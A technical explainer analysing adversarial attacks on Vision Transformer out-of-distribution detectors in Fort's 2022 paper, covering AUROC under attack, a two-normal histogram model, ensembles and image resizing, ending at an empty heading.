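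The crab image was attacked in the other direction, from in-distribution to out-distribution. Its score began near the centre of the in-distribution scores and ended at about 2,800, so a detector with its threshold between the two modes would reject an ordinary CIFAR-100 image. Fort's text places the altered crab at the higher end of the CIFAR-10 scores, but his caption for the airplane puts the CIFAR-10 mode at about 2,800, which would make the crab's final score typical of CIFAR-10. The crab is the paper's only example of an attack in this direction, and all the AUROC results under attack come from altered out-distribution images.

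SVHN is far OOD for this detector, yet the digit's score started only about 200 points above the airplane's. The attack lowered it to about 1,000, the most common score for CIFAR-100 images.

### A test on 128 images

Three images could be unusually easy cases, so Fort also attacked 128 CIFAR-10 test images. Each attack took 30 sign steps of 0.0003, a step size he says he chose arbitrarily. As each image changed, he recorded its score and the size of the total change in both the L2 and L-infinity norms.

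He then interpolated linearly between each image's recorded points to get all 128 scores at the same perturbation size, an L-infinity norm of 1/255 (about 0.00392).

For example, suppose an image scores 1,100 after 13 steps and 1,050 after 14. If at least one colour value has moved in the same direction at every step, the largest change is 13 × 0.0003 = 0.0039 after 13 steps and 0.0042 after 14. The target of 0.00392 lies about 7% of the way between them, so the interpolated score is about 1,096. Because the steps are small, linear interpolation probably adds little error.

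The attack needed at least 14 steps of 0.0003 to reach 1/255. Fort gives no result for a single step of 1/255, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage the original one-step method would have done.

Finally, Fort compared the 128 interpolated scores with the scores of the unaltered CIFAR-100 test images. The AUROC fell from 97.98% to 41.33%. The share of altered images that a fixed threshold would reject depends on where the threshold lies, so the AUROC alone can't be used to determine it.

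Is a sample of 128 images large enough? The AUROC here is an average over the altered images. For each one, you take the share of CIFAR-100 images that score lower, and then you average the 128 shares. Every share lies between 0 and 1, so the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4133 \times 0.5867}{128}} \approx 0.044$$

or 4.4 percentage points. (This leaves out the much smaller error from the CIFAR-100 test set, which has 10,000 images.) A loss of almost 57 points is far too large to be an accident of which images Fort picked.

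At a change of one brightness level, the altered images scored about as high as ordinary CIFAR-100 images, or slightly lower. The airplane's score ended well below the CIFAR-100 mode, so either the attack changed the image by more than one level, or its score was easier to shift than most.

A stronger attack could probably push the AUROC below 41.33% without changing any colour value by more than 1/255. The L-infinity norm measures only the largest change to any colour value. Other values may have gone up in some steps and down in others, ending close to where they started. Fort's procedure doesn't count steps after the first value reaches the limit, but PGD with a limit of 1/255 could keep adjusting the others.

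However, the test may overstate the attack's strength, because an 8-bit image file can't store a change as small as one step of 0.0003. Saving the altered image would round every value to a whole level, erasing some changes and enlarging others. Fort describes no rounding, so his figures apply to an attacker who can pass exact numbers to the network. It's unclear how much of the effect would remain after saving the image to a file.

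### Are far images harder to disguise?

Fort repeated the test with 128 SVHN images. Before the attack, the detector separated them from CIFAR-100 almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.40%. An attack with a change of 1/255 lowered the AUROC to 34.47%.

The far set's AUROC started higher than the near set's and ended lower. Fort calls this weak evidence that far OOD tasks might be more vulnerable to attack, and "weak" seems right. The two AUROCs under attack differ by about 7 points, but the standard error of that difference could be as large as 6 points. The comparison also used only one far set and one near set, and SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 in many ways besides its distance from CIFAR-100.

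The test better supports the more modest claim that a high AUROC on far images doesn't protect them from attack. AUROC is a poor measure of how far an image's score has to fall before the detector treats the image as familiar. The score of the digit that Fort shows had to fall only slightly further than the airplane's. A higher starting score may also make the first steps of the attack more effective, since the Mahalanobis gradient tends to grow with distance from the class mean.

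### What would you need to repeat the attack?

Someone who followed the equations in Fort's paper literally would get a different attack. The update is printed as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon\, g(x)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the score. This adds the raw gradient, although the text and the captions say that the attack used its sign. The difference affects the step count. With the raw gradient, the size of each step would depend on the size of the gradient, and you couldn't work out that the attack needs at least 14 steps to reach 1/255. The equation also has $g(x)$ where a repeated attack needs $g(x_t)$, the gradient at the current image.

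The stray minus sign in Fort's equation for the Mahalanobis score causes another problem. If the equation is taken literally, the crab's score would start near −1,000, and raising it would move the crab closer to a class mean, making a familiar image look even more familiar. The surrounding text, where the distance is called an uncertainty score and the negated distance a confidence score, doesn't settle which sign is meant. The figures fit the repeated sign step from the previous section, applied to the distance without the minus sign.

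The 97.98% figure probably comes from a single ViT-L/16, as the captions and the results for the individual scores indicate, because the attack was on a single network. In one passage, however, the figure is attributed to an ensemble, a group of networks whose scores are averaged, with a citation to the 2021 paper. The highest comparable figure that Fort and colleagues report in 2021 is 96.23%, from a smaller Vision Transformer combined with a convolutional network.

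The three single-image attacks are harder to reconstruct than the test on 128 images because their captions give a step size of 0.0001 but no number of steps. At that size, it would take about 40 steps to change a colour value by one brightness level (1/255). Fort describes the method as taking repeated steps and uses the crab as an example, so there was almost certainly more than one step, but the total change to each picture is unknown.

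According to Fort's abstract, the code is on GitHub. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists his repository for the 2021 paper and dates its last update to January 2022. The repository's readme describes a notebook that rebuilds a Vision Transformer detector for CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 in about 20 minutes on a free GPU. The notebook computes the Mahalanobis distance, the Relative Mahalanobis distance and MSP on unaltered images. The readme doesn't mention an attack, so it doesn't show how many steps the attacks on the airplane, crab and digit images took.

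### How far does the result apply?

Both of the main results, 41.33% and 34.47%, come from the Mahalanobis distance on one fine-tuned ViT-L/16. They are enough to show that a detector can rank unaltered images almost perfectly and still be easy to fool, but not how easily other detectors, or even another copy of the same network, could be fooled. The other networks in the paper also belong to the Vision Transformer family or include a model from it.

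Fine-tuning the same network again can give a noticeably different detector. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports five fine-tuning runs of ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis AUROC against CIFAR-10 averaged 91.13%, with a standard deviation of 7.86 points. The best run reached 95.23%, close to the 95.53% that Fort and colleagues had published for that network. These results are for unaltered images, but results under attack may also vary between runs. The sampling error calculated above covers only the choice of images, so it doesn't include this variation.

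Fort's attack also needs white-box access. The pre-trained weights and the CIFAR-100 images are public, so an attacker without this access could fine-tune a similar network and use it to make the altered images. Fort didn't test whether images altered for one network also fool another.

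## How should a score shift be read against the histograms?

In Fort's experiment, the attack lowered the airplane image's Mahalanobis distance by about 2,200. That number means little by itself, partly because the unit is arbitrary. Researchers who halve the squared distance would record a fall of 1,100 for the same image and attack. To interpret the fall, you need to know how far above the threshold the image started and how wide the histograms are. If the threshold is 2,000, a fall of 1,000 is enough for an image that started at 2,500 to be accepted as in-distribution, but not for one that started at 4,000.

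### The margin of a single image

For an out-distribution image that the detector rejects, the margin is the distance from its score down to the threshold $\tau$:

$$m(x) = s(x) - \tau$$

An out-to-in attack succeeds once it lowers the score by at least $s(x) - \tau$, where $s(x)$ is the image's original score and $\tau$ is the detection threshold. An in-to-out attack on a familiar image has to raise the score by more than $\tau - s(x)$.

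Elsewhere in machine learning, "margin" often means a distance between inputs. In *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019), for example, it is the smallest distance from a sample to the decision boundary. An attacker cares about that distance because the perturbation limit applies to pixels. The margin in score units gives a quick estimate of it. An FGSM step of size $\epsilon$ lowers the linearised score by $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, where $g$ is the score's gradient, so it reaches the threshold at about

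$$\epsilon^* \approx \frac{m(x)}{\|g\|_1}$$

*Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) derives the same estimate for any norm. The divisor is the dual norm of the gradient, which is L1 for an L-infinity limit and L2 for an L2 limit.

The three-pixel gradient used earlier has an L1 norm of 5.5. If that image scores 0.022 above the threshold, the estimated step needed to reach the threshold is 0.022 / 5.5 = 0.004, or about one brightness level. A second image with the same margin and a gradient ten times smaller would need about ten levels. A small step can therefore move an image across the threshold despite a large margin if the gradient is also large.

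The estimate is exact for a linear score, as long as no pixel hits its brightness limit. For a squared distance to one class mean, with linear features, the estimate is too low because the linear approximation overstates how far the score falls. In a real network, it can be too high or too low. A tester can check it by running PGD at several perturbation limits and recording the smallest one at which each image crosses the threshold. This gives only an upper bound, since a better attack might succeed with a smaller change.

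### A model with two normal histograms

Fort gives the peaks of the two histograms and the AUROC, but no standard deviations or threshold. To illustrate how these quantities are related, we can model both histograms as normal curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, centred at 1,000 for CIFAR-100 and 2,800 for CIFAR-10. The real histograms differ from this model.

Medical statisticians use the same model, which they call binormal, for blood tests and other diagnostic measurements. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024), in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, give its formula for AUROC. With equal widths it becomes

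$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{out}}-\mu_{\text{in}}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because AUROC compares two random scores, and the difference between them varies more than either score does.

The AUROC on unaltered images was 97.98%, and $\Phi(2.05)$ is about 0.9798. This gives the width:

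$$\frac{2800-1000}{\sigma\sqrt{2}} = 2.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma \approx 621$$

In a normal distribution, 95% of the values lie below the point 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The threshold is therefore

$$\tau = 1000 + 1.645 \times 621 \approx 2021$$

A typical CIFAR-10 image scores 2,800, which gives it a margin of about 780 points, or 1.25 standard deviations. The detector already accepts about 10% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, because $\Phi(-1.25)$ is about 0.105. The airplane's score fell by 2,200 points, almost three times the typical margin.

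For a typical image to cross with a change of one brightness level, the L1 norm of the gradient would have to be about 780 × 255, or 199,000. Spread over 442,368 colour values, that is an average of 0.45 each. Changing all of them by 1/255 would then be enough to fool the detector, even though changing a single one from its minimum to its maximum would move the linearised score by less than half a point on average.

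### What does an AUROC under attack mean at a fixed threshold?

Within this model, the share of out-distribution images that the detector accepts depends only on the AUROC:

$$\text{FPR95} = \Phi\left(1.645 - \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of $\Phi$, converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For Fort's attacked AUROC of 41.33%, $\Phi^{-1}$ gives −0.219, and multiplying by $\sqrt{2}$ gives −0.31. The attacked histogram's centre is therefore about 808, which is 0.31 standard deviations below the familiar histogram's centre. The accepted share is $\Phi(1.645 + 0.31)$, or about 97%.

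| AUROC | Centre of the out-distribution scores, in standard deviations from the familiar mean | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 97.98% | +2.90 | about 10% |
| 71.84% | +0.82 | about 80% |
| 50% | 0 | 95% |
| 41.33% | −0.31 | about 97% |

The second row is the AUROC of the Relative Mahalanobis distance under the same attack. In this model, a detector with an AUROC of 72% lets through four attacked images in five, although the figure may suggest that it still catches most of them. AUROC counts every familiar image that an attacked image outscores, but a detector with its threshold at the 95th percentile rejects an attacked image only if it outscores about 95% of the familiar ones.

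The accepted share includes images that would have passed without the attack. The crossing rate isolates the attack's effect, because it is the share of initially rejected images that the attack brings to the threshold or below it. For the Relative Mahalanobis distance, the unattacked AUROC was 97.11%, which corresponds to about 15% accepted in the model. If the attack never pushes an accepted image back above the threshold, the crossing rate is (80 − 15) / (100 − 15), or 76%. For the plain Mahalanobis distance, it is about 97%.

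In 2026, Stoica and colleagues attacked PRO-GEN, a detector that perturbs each image to lower the classifier's confidence and then computes a generalised entropy. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and an attack limit of 4/255, the AUROC was 41.28%, almost the same as Fort's. The detector accepted 96.73% of the attacked images, close to the model's prediction of about 97%.

The match isn't always this close. At 2/255, a related detector called PRO-fDBD had an AUROC of 74.88%, from which the model predicts that it would accept 76% of the attacked images. The measured figure was 61.83%. These figures are averages over several out-distribution sets, which adds some error. Because the formula is nonlinear, applying it to an average AUROC doesn't give the exact average acceptance rate.

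### Where the model goes wrong

A squared distance can't be negative, but a normal curve with mean 1,000 and standard deviation 621 puts about 5% of the familiar images below zero. Fort's 1,000 and 2,800 are also approximate peaks, which differ from the means if the histograms are lopsided. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki call the binormal model theoretical and say real data don't follow it, particularly in small samples.

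A more serious problem is that an attack changes the shape of a histogram as well as its position. Some images have steep gradients and fall a long way, while others barely move, which can stretch the histogram. An attack can also squeeze many images against the lowest possible score. *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* gives the binormal formula for unequal widths, which shows how much this matters. With $r$ as the width of the attacked histogram divided by the width of the familiar one, the accepted share is

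$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{1+r^2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) - 1.645}{r}\right)$$

| Width of the attacked histogram | Accepted at AUROC 71.84% | Accepted at AUROC 41.33% |
|---|---|---|
| Half the familiar width | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Equal | 80% | 97% |
| Twice the familiar width | 57% | 86% |

An AUROC of 71.84% could therefore mean that the detector accepts just over half of the attacked images or nearly all of them. The conclusion for an AUROC of 41.33% is safer, because the detector accepts most of the attacked images in every row.

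Even without an attack, AUROC doesn't show how far apart a detector's two histograms are. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, simulated nine detectors in three groups. Within each group, the AUROCs were nearly identical but the histograms were very different. One detector had an AUROC above 95%, but its histograms were so close together that a slightly misplaced threshold would cause many errors. An attacker could cause similar errors by shifting that detector's scores only a little.

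### AUROC below 50%

When an AUROC falls below 50%, the attacked images usually score as more familiar than the in-distribution images. In the two-normal model, the airplane's final score of about 600 would be lower than roughly three quarters of the CIFAR-100 scores.

Reversing a detector's score wouldn't help if an attack has pushed its AUROC far below 50%. In ordinary statistics, an AUROC that low often means that the sign is wrong, and reversing the test makes it useful. Here, the reversed score would have an AUROC of only about 2% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and the attacker could attack the reversed score instead. Rejecting unusually low scores as well as high ones would catch some images whose scores the attack pushed too low, but an attacker who knew about the second threshold could keep the score between the two.

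Pushing the AUROC far below 50% also gains the attacker little at the usual threshold. When Stoica and colleagues doubled the limit from 4/255 to 8/255 in their attack on MSP, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC fell from 25.06% to 3.76%, but the accepted share rose only from 99.27% to 99.99%.

### One image or many?

A single altered picture can show that an attack is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often the attack works. The author may have chosen the picture because the attack worked well on it, or its score may have started near the threshold. Even if the picture was picked at random from the rejected images, an attack with a crossing rate of only 5% would succeed on it one time in twenty. To have at least the same chance of succeeding on all of 128 randomly chosen images, an attack would need a crossing rate of at least about 97.7%.

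Histograms also show whether the images' scores shifted together. A moderate fall in the average could come from every score dropping a little and staying above the threshold, or from half of the scores crossing it while the rest don't change.

### Attacks on both sides

Unlike Fort, some researchers also attack the familiar images to raise their scores when measuring AUROC, so the two histograms move toward each other and can pass each other. Azizmalayeri and colleagues note that this effectively doubles the perturbation budget. In 2022 they tested a Vision Transformer with a Mahalanobis score, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and a limit of 8/255. Its AUROC fell from 99.5% to 49.5% when they attacked only the out-distribution images, to 13.6% with only the familiar images attacked, and to 0.0% with both.

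If each attack moves its histogram by 1,000 points in the two-normal model, lowering only the out-distribution scores leaves their mean 800 points above the familiar mean, with an AUROC of 82%. Raising the familiar scores as well puts the out-distribution mean 200 points below the familiar mean, and the AUROC drops to 41%.

At the fixed threshold of 2,021, the detector accepts 64% of the attacked unfamiliar images under either attack, but the second attack also makes it reject 49% of the familiar images. If a tester recomputes the threshold from the attacked familiar images, the threshold rises to 3,021 and the FPR95 to 98%. A deployed detector would normally keep the threshold its engineers had set beforehand, so 64% and 49% describe its behaviour better.

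### What should a report of an attack include?

A paper should plot both histograms before and after the attack, on the same axis and with the threshold marked. Azizmalayeri and colleagues did much of this for two defended detectors, plotting the scores without an attack and then with each side attacked separately. These plots show whether the scores moved, spread out or piled up at one end.

The threshold should come from unattacked familiar images, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend using the same one for every out-distribution set. In 2023, they showed how much results can vary at one threshold by testing ODIN on a CIFAR-10 classifier. ODIN is a detector that adjusts the softmax and perturbs its input. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it accepted 4.30% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, but 50.92% of the SVHN digits. They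 also suggest plotting both kinds of error against the threshold. Comparing these curves before and after an attack would show whether a different threshold could have limited the damage.

The crossing rate is best reported for each perturbation limit, along with the number of images and the share accepted before the attack. AUROC is still useful for comparison with other papers, but its value can depend on how ties are counted. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) gives half credit when two scores are equal. After an attack on MSP, many altered images may have a score of exactly −1, as very confident familiar images do. If every score in both sets were −1, half credit would give an AUROC of 50%, while counting only strict wins would give 0%.

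The last item is a random-noise control, in which the tester changes every colour value by the same amount as in the attack, but in random directions, and counts the crossings again. Such noise would typically have moved Fort's airplane by only 3 or 4 points, as roughly estimated earlier. If every image in the two-normal model moved by about that much, only around one rejected image in 2,000 would cross the threshold, compared with about 97% under the attack. If noise moved nearly as many images across as the attack did, the detector would be failing under small disturbances of any kind, and the attack's use of the gradient would explain little of the damage.

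## Which choices of score, model and image size made the shift smaller?

In the same 2022 paper, Fort also attacked three other scores, a pair of networks with averaged scores, and the original 32 × 32 images before enlargement. All the comparisons limit the change to one brightness level (1/255), with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. The size of the attacked image mattered most. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC under attack was 93.11% for the small images and 41.33% for the enlarged ones. The Relative Mahalanobis distance raised the AUROC for the enlarged images to 71.84%, but in a later test with other data its advantage was much smaller, and sometimes there was none.

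### Four scores under the same attack

Three of the scores came from the same fine-tuned ViT-L/16. CLIP is a separate network that was not fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, so its result depends on the network as well as the score.

| Score (2022) | AUROC before | AUROC under attack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with two word lists | 94.68% | under 10% | over 84 |
| MSP | 94.28% | 27.48% | 66.80 |
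| Mahalanobis | 97.98% | 41.33% | 56.65 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.11% | 71.84% | 25.27 |

The two distances differ by 30 points under attack. With 128 attacked images for each, the standard error of that difference is at most about 6 points, so chance can't explain it.

MSP's large drop is partly due to its lower starting point, because its two histograms were closer together than the Mahalanobis ones before the attack. In the two-normal model from the previous section, the attack moved the histogram by about 3.1 standard deviations for MSP, 3.2 for Mahalanobis and 1.9 for Relative Mahalanobis, so MSP was no easier to shift than Mahalanobis. The estimate is rough, because MSP scores pile up near −1 and don't follow a normal curve.

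The Relative Mahalanobis distance still failed on individual images. Fort shows a CIFAR-10 image whose relative distance fell from about 300, near the CIFAR-10 peak, to about −50, well inside the CIFAR-100 range.

Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, found that detectors built on CLIP and similar networks cope well with ordinary image noise but are sensitive to the wording of their text prompts. This finding and CLIP's result can both be true, since noise doesn't follow the gradient and its effects on the score mostly cancel. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) describes CLIP, used as a classifier, as highly vulnerable to small perturbations by an attacker who knows its weights. An attacker who can submit only images can't change the prompts, so the image is the more likely target.

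### Why might subtracting a background distance help?

Fort considers the smaller drop consistent with the greater stability that Ren and colleagues reported in 2021. However, their finding was about stability during training, and a score that is stable during training can still be easy to attack. In a network for genetic sequences, the AUROC of the plain distance rose to 66.19% and then fell to 53.10% as training continued, while that of the relative distance rose and levelled off.

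A possible explanation is that the subtraction cancels part of the attack's effect. The covariance used in the subtracted distance is the shared within-class covariance plus the spread of the class means:

$$\Sigma_0 = \Sigma + \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}(\mu_k-\mu_0)(\mu_k-\mu_0)^{\top}$$

where $N_k$ is the number of training images in class $k$. Suppose that a feature has the same mean in every class and is uncorrelated with the other features. It then adds the same amount to both distances, and the subtraction removes it. Moving that feature lowers the plain distance but leaves the relative distance unchanged.

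For example, a dataset could have two equally common classes and two uncorrelated features. Feature A has a mean of −3 in one class and 3 in the other, with a variance of 1 within each class and 10 overall. Feature B has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both classes.

| Features of the image | Distance to the nearest class | Distance to all the data | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 4 (start) | 20 | 16.1 | 3.9 |
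| A = 1, B = 3 | 13 | 9.1 | 3.9 |
| A = 2, B = 4 | 17 | 16.4 | 0.6 |

An attacker can lower the plain distance most by moving feature B, but can lower the relative distance only by moving feature A, which distinguishes the classes. If a real network has many features like B, using the relative distance takes away many of the attacker's ways of lowering the score.

This is only a hypothesis, and Fort didn't test it by recording the two distances separately during the attack. Ren and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning makes most features useful for telling familiar from unfamiliar images. If so, Fort's fine-tuned network would have few features like B, which counts against the hypothesis. But an attacker might still be able to exploit features that vary little among ordinary images.

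Alternatively, the attack may have worked less well on this score. The gradient of the relative distance is the difference between two terms that can be large and nearly equal, so its signs may change more often from step to step. Thirty steps of a fixed size might then end up further from the strongest possible attack than they do for the plain distance. A longer PGD attack with several step sizes would show whether the gap closes.

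The relative distance's advantage over the plain distance was much smaller on SVHN, the far out-of-distribution set. In Fort's 2022 results, the attack lowered the relative distance's AUROC from 97.19% to 43.22%, about 9 points above the plain distance's 34.47%, with a standard error of up to 6 points. Fort concluded that the benefit was smaller or absent on this set.

### Did later tests find the same ranking?

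Later in 2022, Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested the same three scores on a Vision Transformer. The table gives the AUROC after a PGD attack on only the unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each figure is the average over eight unfamiliar datasets, including handwritten digits, indoor and outdoor scenes, birds and flowers.

| Familiar data | Perturbation limit | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
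|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 15.7% | 32.7% | 37.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 12.9% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 28.0% | 57.1% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 17.2% | 49.5% | 44.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4/255 | 4.0% | 20.8% | 25.0% |

MSP came last every time, which agrees with Fort's ranking. The relative distance led by 4 to 8 points when the familiar data were CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, and trailed by 5 to 8 points when they were CIFAR-10. None of these differences is close to the 30 points Fort found.

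The new test doesn't refute Fort's result. Its perturbation limits were four and eight times as large as his, and a lead at a limit of one brightness level could shrink at larger limits. Many of the unfamiliar sets were also far from the familiar data, and Fort's lead had already shrunk on SVHN. The attack on the CIFAR detectors took only ten steps. Azizmalayeri and colleagues checked that ten steps were enough for two defended networks, but they didn't check the Vision Transformer. A more thorough attack could change the ranking of the two distances again.

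The ranking was different when they altered the familiar images to make them look unfamiliar. With CIFAR-100 and a limit of 4/255, the AUROC was 9.4% for the plain distance, 36.2% for MSP and 36.6% for the relative distance. The plain distance also did worst with CIFAR-10 (26.0%, against 57.8% for MSP and 52.6% for the relative distance), while on Tiny ImageNet all three scores had AUROCs near 20%. A distance can grow without limit, whereas MSP can't rise above the value it takes when all classes are equally likely. MSP's better result in this direction may also be partly due to a weak attack, since MSP's gradient nearly vanishes on confidently recognised images.

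Newer results give no reason to trust MSP or the plain distance. *RODEO* (2025) reports that PGD with 1,000 steps reduced the AUROC of an MSP detector on a Vision Transformer from 95.1% to 0.0% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. The attack probably altered both sets of images, because the paper's figure for another detector, ATD, is 54.8%, close to the 55.3% that Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured when they attacked both sets.

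Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, used large, visible changes that made pictures hard to recognise while the classifier kept its original label. Detectors based on MSP and energy flagged none of the altered pictures. A Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them when the attacker ignored the Mahalanobis distance, but an attacker who also targeted that distance could evade the detector while keeping the original label.

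### Two networks instead of one

Fort also averaged the scores of two networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, ViT-L/16 and R50+ViT-L/32. The second passes the image through a convolutional network before a Vision Transformer. Both took images of 224 × 224 pixels. He attacked the averaged score using the gradient through both networks.

| Network (2022) | Score | AUROC before | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
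| ViT-L/16 | Mahalanobis | 97.72% | 56.14% |
| R50+ViT-L/32 | Mahalanobis | 96.95% | 54.94% |
| Both, averaged | Mahalanobis | 97.91% | 68.67% |
| ViT-L/16 | Relative Mahalanobis | 96.92% | 69.82% |
| R50+ViT-L/32 | Relative Mahalanobis | 97.09% | 68.53% |
| Both, averaged | Relative Mahalanobis | 97.69% | 78.64% |

Averaging the networks gave a score about 12.5 points higher than the better single network with the plain distance, and about 9 points higher with the relative distance. The paper prints the relative ensemble's drop as 9.05 points, a misprint for 19.05 (97.69 − 78.64). The correct drop is still the smallest of the six, but the misprint makes the ensemble look about twice as robust as it was. In the two-normal model, a detector with an AUROC of 78.64% accepts about 70% of the attacked images.

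Averaging helps when the networks disagree about which way a pixel should move. If their scores have gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, an FGSM step lowers the linearised average score by

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}\|g_1+g_2\|_1 \le \frac{\epsilon}{2}\big(\|g_1\|_1+\|g_2\|_1\big)$$

The two sides are equal only if no pixel has gradients of opposite sign in the two networks. For example, if one network has the three-pixel gradient (4, −1, 0.5) from earlier and a second has (3, 2, −0.5), each gradient has an L1 norm of 5.5. With a limit of 0.01, an attack on either network alone lowers that network's score by 0.055. The average gradient is (3.5, 0.5, 0), so the joint attack lowers the average score by only 0.04. The reduction is smaller because the two gradients partly cancel at the second pixel and completely cancel at the third.

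If the networks' gradients were unrelated and had normally distributed entries of similar size, averaging $N$ networks would reduce the shift to $1/\sqrt{N}$ of its former size, a reduction of about 29% for two networks. Networks trained on the same images probably have partly similar gradients, so the real benefit should be smaller. For the plain distance, the two-normal model gives a shift of about 2.5 standard deviations for the single networks and 2.2 for the ensemble, a reduction of roughly 14%. Averaging can also narrow the histograms, so this comparison may understate how much the raw shift shrank.

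Fort averaged the raw scores, so a network with a much wider range of scores would dominate the average. He tested only one pair of networks, which doesn't show whether a third would help or whether the two need different designs. The test also assumes that the attacker has both networks. An attacker with only one would need changes that also work on the other, and Fort didn't test whether they do.

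Comparing these results with the earlier 41.33% would exaggerate the benefit of the ensemble, because ViT-L/16 alone reached 56.14% at 224 × 224, about 15 points higher. The smaller input gave the attacker 150,528 colour values to change instead of 442,368, which may explain the difference, but the two versions of the network could also differ in other ways. With the relative distance, the version with the smaller input did slightly worse than the one with the larger input (69.82% against 71.84%).

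### Attacking the small image

In the main experiment, Fort attacked the images after enlarging them. In another test, Fort included the enlargement in the gradient calculation, so the attack changed the small image, which was then enlarged. Both tests used the same network and detector.

| Attacked image (2022) | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 97.98% | 97.11% |
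| 32 × 32, then enlarged | 93.11% | 90.13% |
| 384 × 384 | 41.33% | 71.84% |

In Fort's results for the small images, the plain distance had a slightly higher final AUROC than the relative distance and a slightly smaller drop. Fort nevertheless claims that the benefit of the relative distance persists at this size, or at least that the two perform comparably under weak attacks. The plain distance's 3-point lead is too small to show which distance is better, because the comparison used only 32 attacked images, according to its caption, and the standard error of each small-image figure could be as large as 5 points. The 52-point gap between image sizes is much larger than that error.

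Even with the small images, when the two-normal model used the plain distance, the attack raised the share of unfamiliar images it accepted from about 10% to about a third.

The result has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose that every colour value in the enlarged image is a weighted average of values in the small image $x$:

$$(Ux)_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i, \qquad w_{ji}\ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_{ji}=1$$

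Here $U$ is the enlargement. Now let an attacker add a perturbation $\delta$ to the small image, with no entry larger than $\epsilon$. In the enlarged image, the change to value $j$ is at most

$$|(U\delta)_j| \le \sum_i w_{ji}\,|\delta_i| \le \epsilon\sum_i w_{ji} = \epsilon$$

The enlarged values also stay between 0 and 1 if the small ones do, because an average can't lie outside the range of the numbers it combines. So whatever the attacker can do through the small image is also allowed in a direct attack on the large one, and the best direct attack lowers the score at least as far:

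$$\min_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} s(Ux+\eta) \;\le\; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} s\big(U(x+\delta)\big)$$

where both minimums include only images with values between 0 and 1.

An attacker who changes the enlarged image can also make patterns that no change to the original can produce. Suppose the enlargement turns a row of two pixels, $a$ and $b$, into the three pixels $a$, $(a+b)/2$ and $b$. An attacker can raise both ends of the long row by $\epsilon$ and lower the middle by $\epsilon$. No change to the short row can do this, because raising both of its pixels also raises the middle one. In Fort's experiment, the original image has 3,072 values and the enlarged one has 442,368, so changes to the original can produce only a small part of the patterns possible in the enlarged image.

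The proof depends on how the image is enlarged. Fort used the standard resizing function in TensorFlow, a machine learning library, but didn't name the type of interpolation. The function's default, bilinear interpolation, meets both conditions, but bicubic interpolation doesn't because some of its weights are negative. Halfway between two pixels in a row, its weights can be −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16, whose absolute values add up to 1.25. A perturbation of $\epsilon$ in the small image could then grow to $1.25\epsilon$ in the large one, which is more than a direct attack may use.

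The proof also covers only the L-infinity limit. Copying each pixel of the small image into a 12 × 12 block leaves the largest change the same but makes the perturbation's L2 norm 12 times larger. Under the same L2 limit, a perturbation allowed on the small image may therefore exceed the limit on the large one.

The proof also doesn't give the size of the advantage, which depends on how much of the gradient cancels. If the enlargement copies each pixel into a 12 × 12 block, a gradient entry for the small image is the sum of 144 entries for the large one. If those 144 entries have the same sign, nothing cancels and the FGSM shift is not reduced. If their signs are unrelated and their sizes similar, the sum is typically about 12 times a single entry instead of 144 times, so the shift is about 12 times smaller. This resembles the cancellation in an ensemble, but it occurs between neighbouring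 pixels instead of networks.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* also derives a factor of 12, by a different argument. Under its square-root rule for networks with random starting weights, 144 times as many inputs make the L1 norm of the gradient 12 times larger. In the paper's experiments this growth persisted after training, though stronger regularisation, which penalises large gradients, weakened it. Fort's figures suggest a factor of only about four. In the two-normal model, the plain-distance histogram moved about 0.8 standard deviations for the small images and 3.2 for the large ones. The factor may be smaller because neighbouring gradient entries agree more often than chance, or because the score's curvature limited the stronger attack.

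### Saving the attacked image

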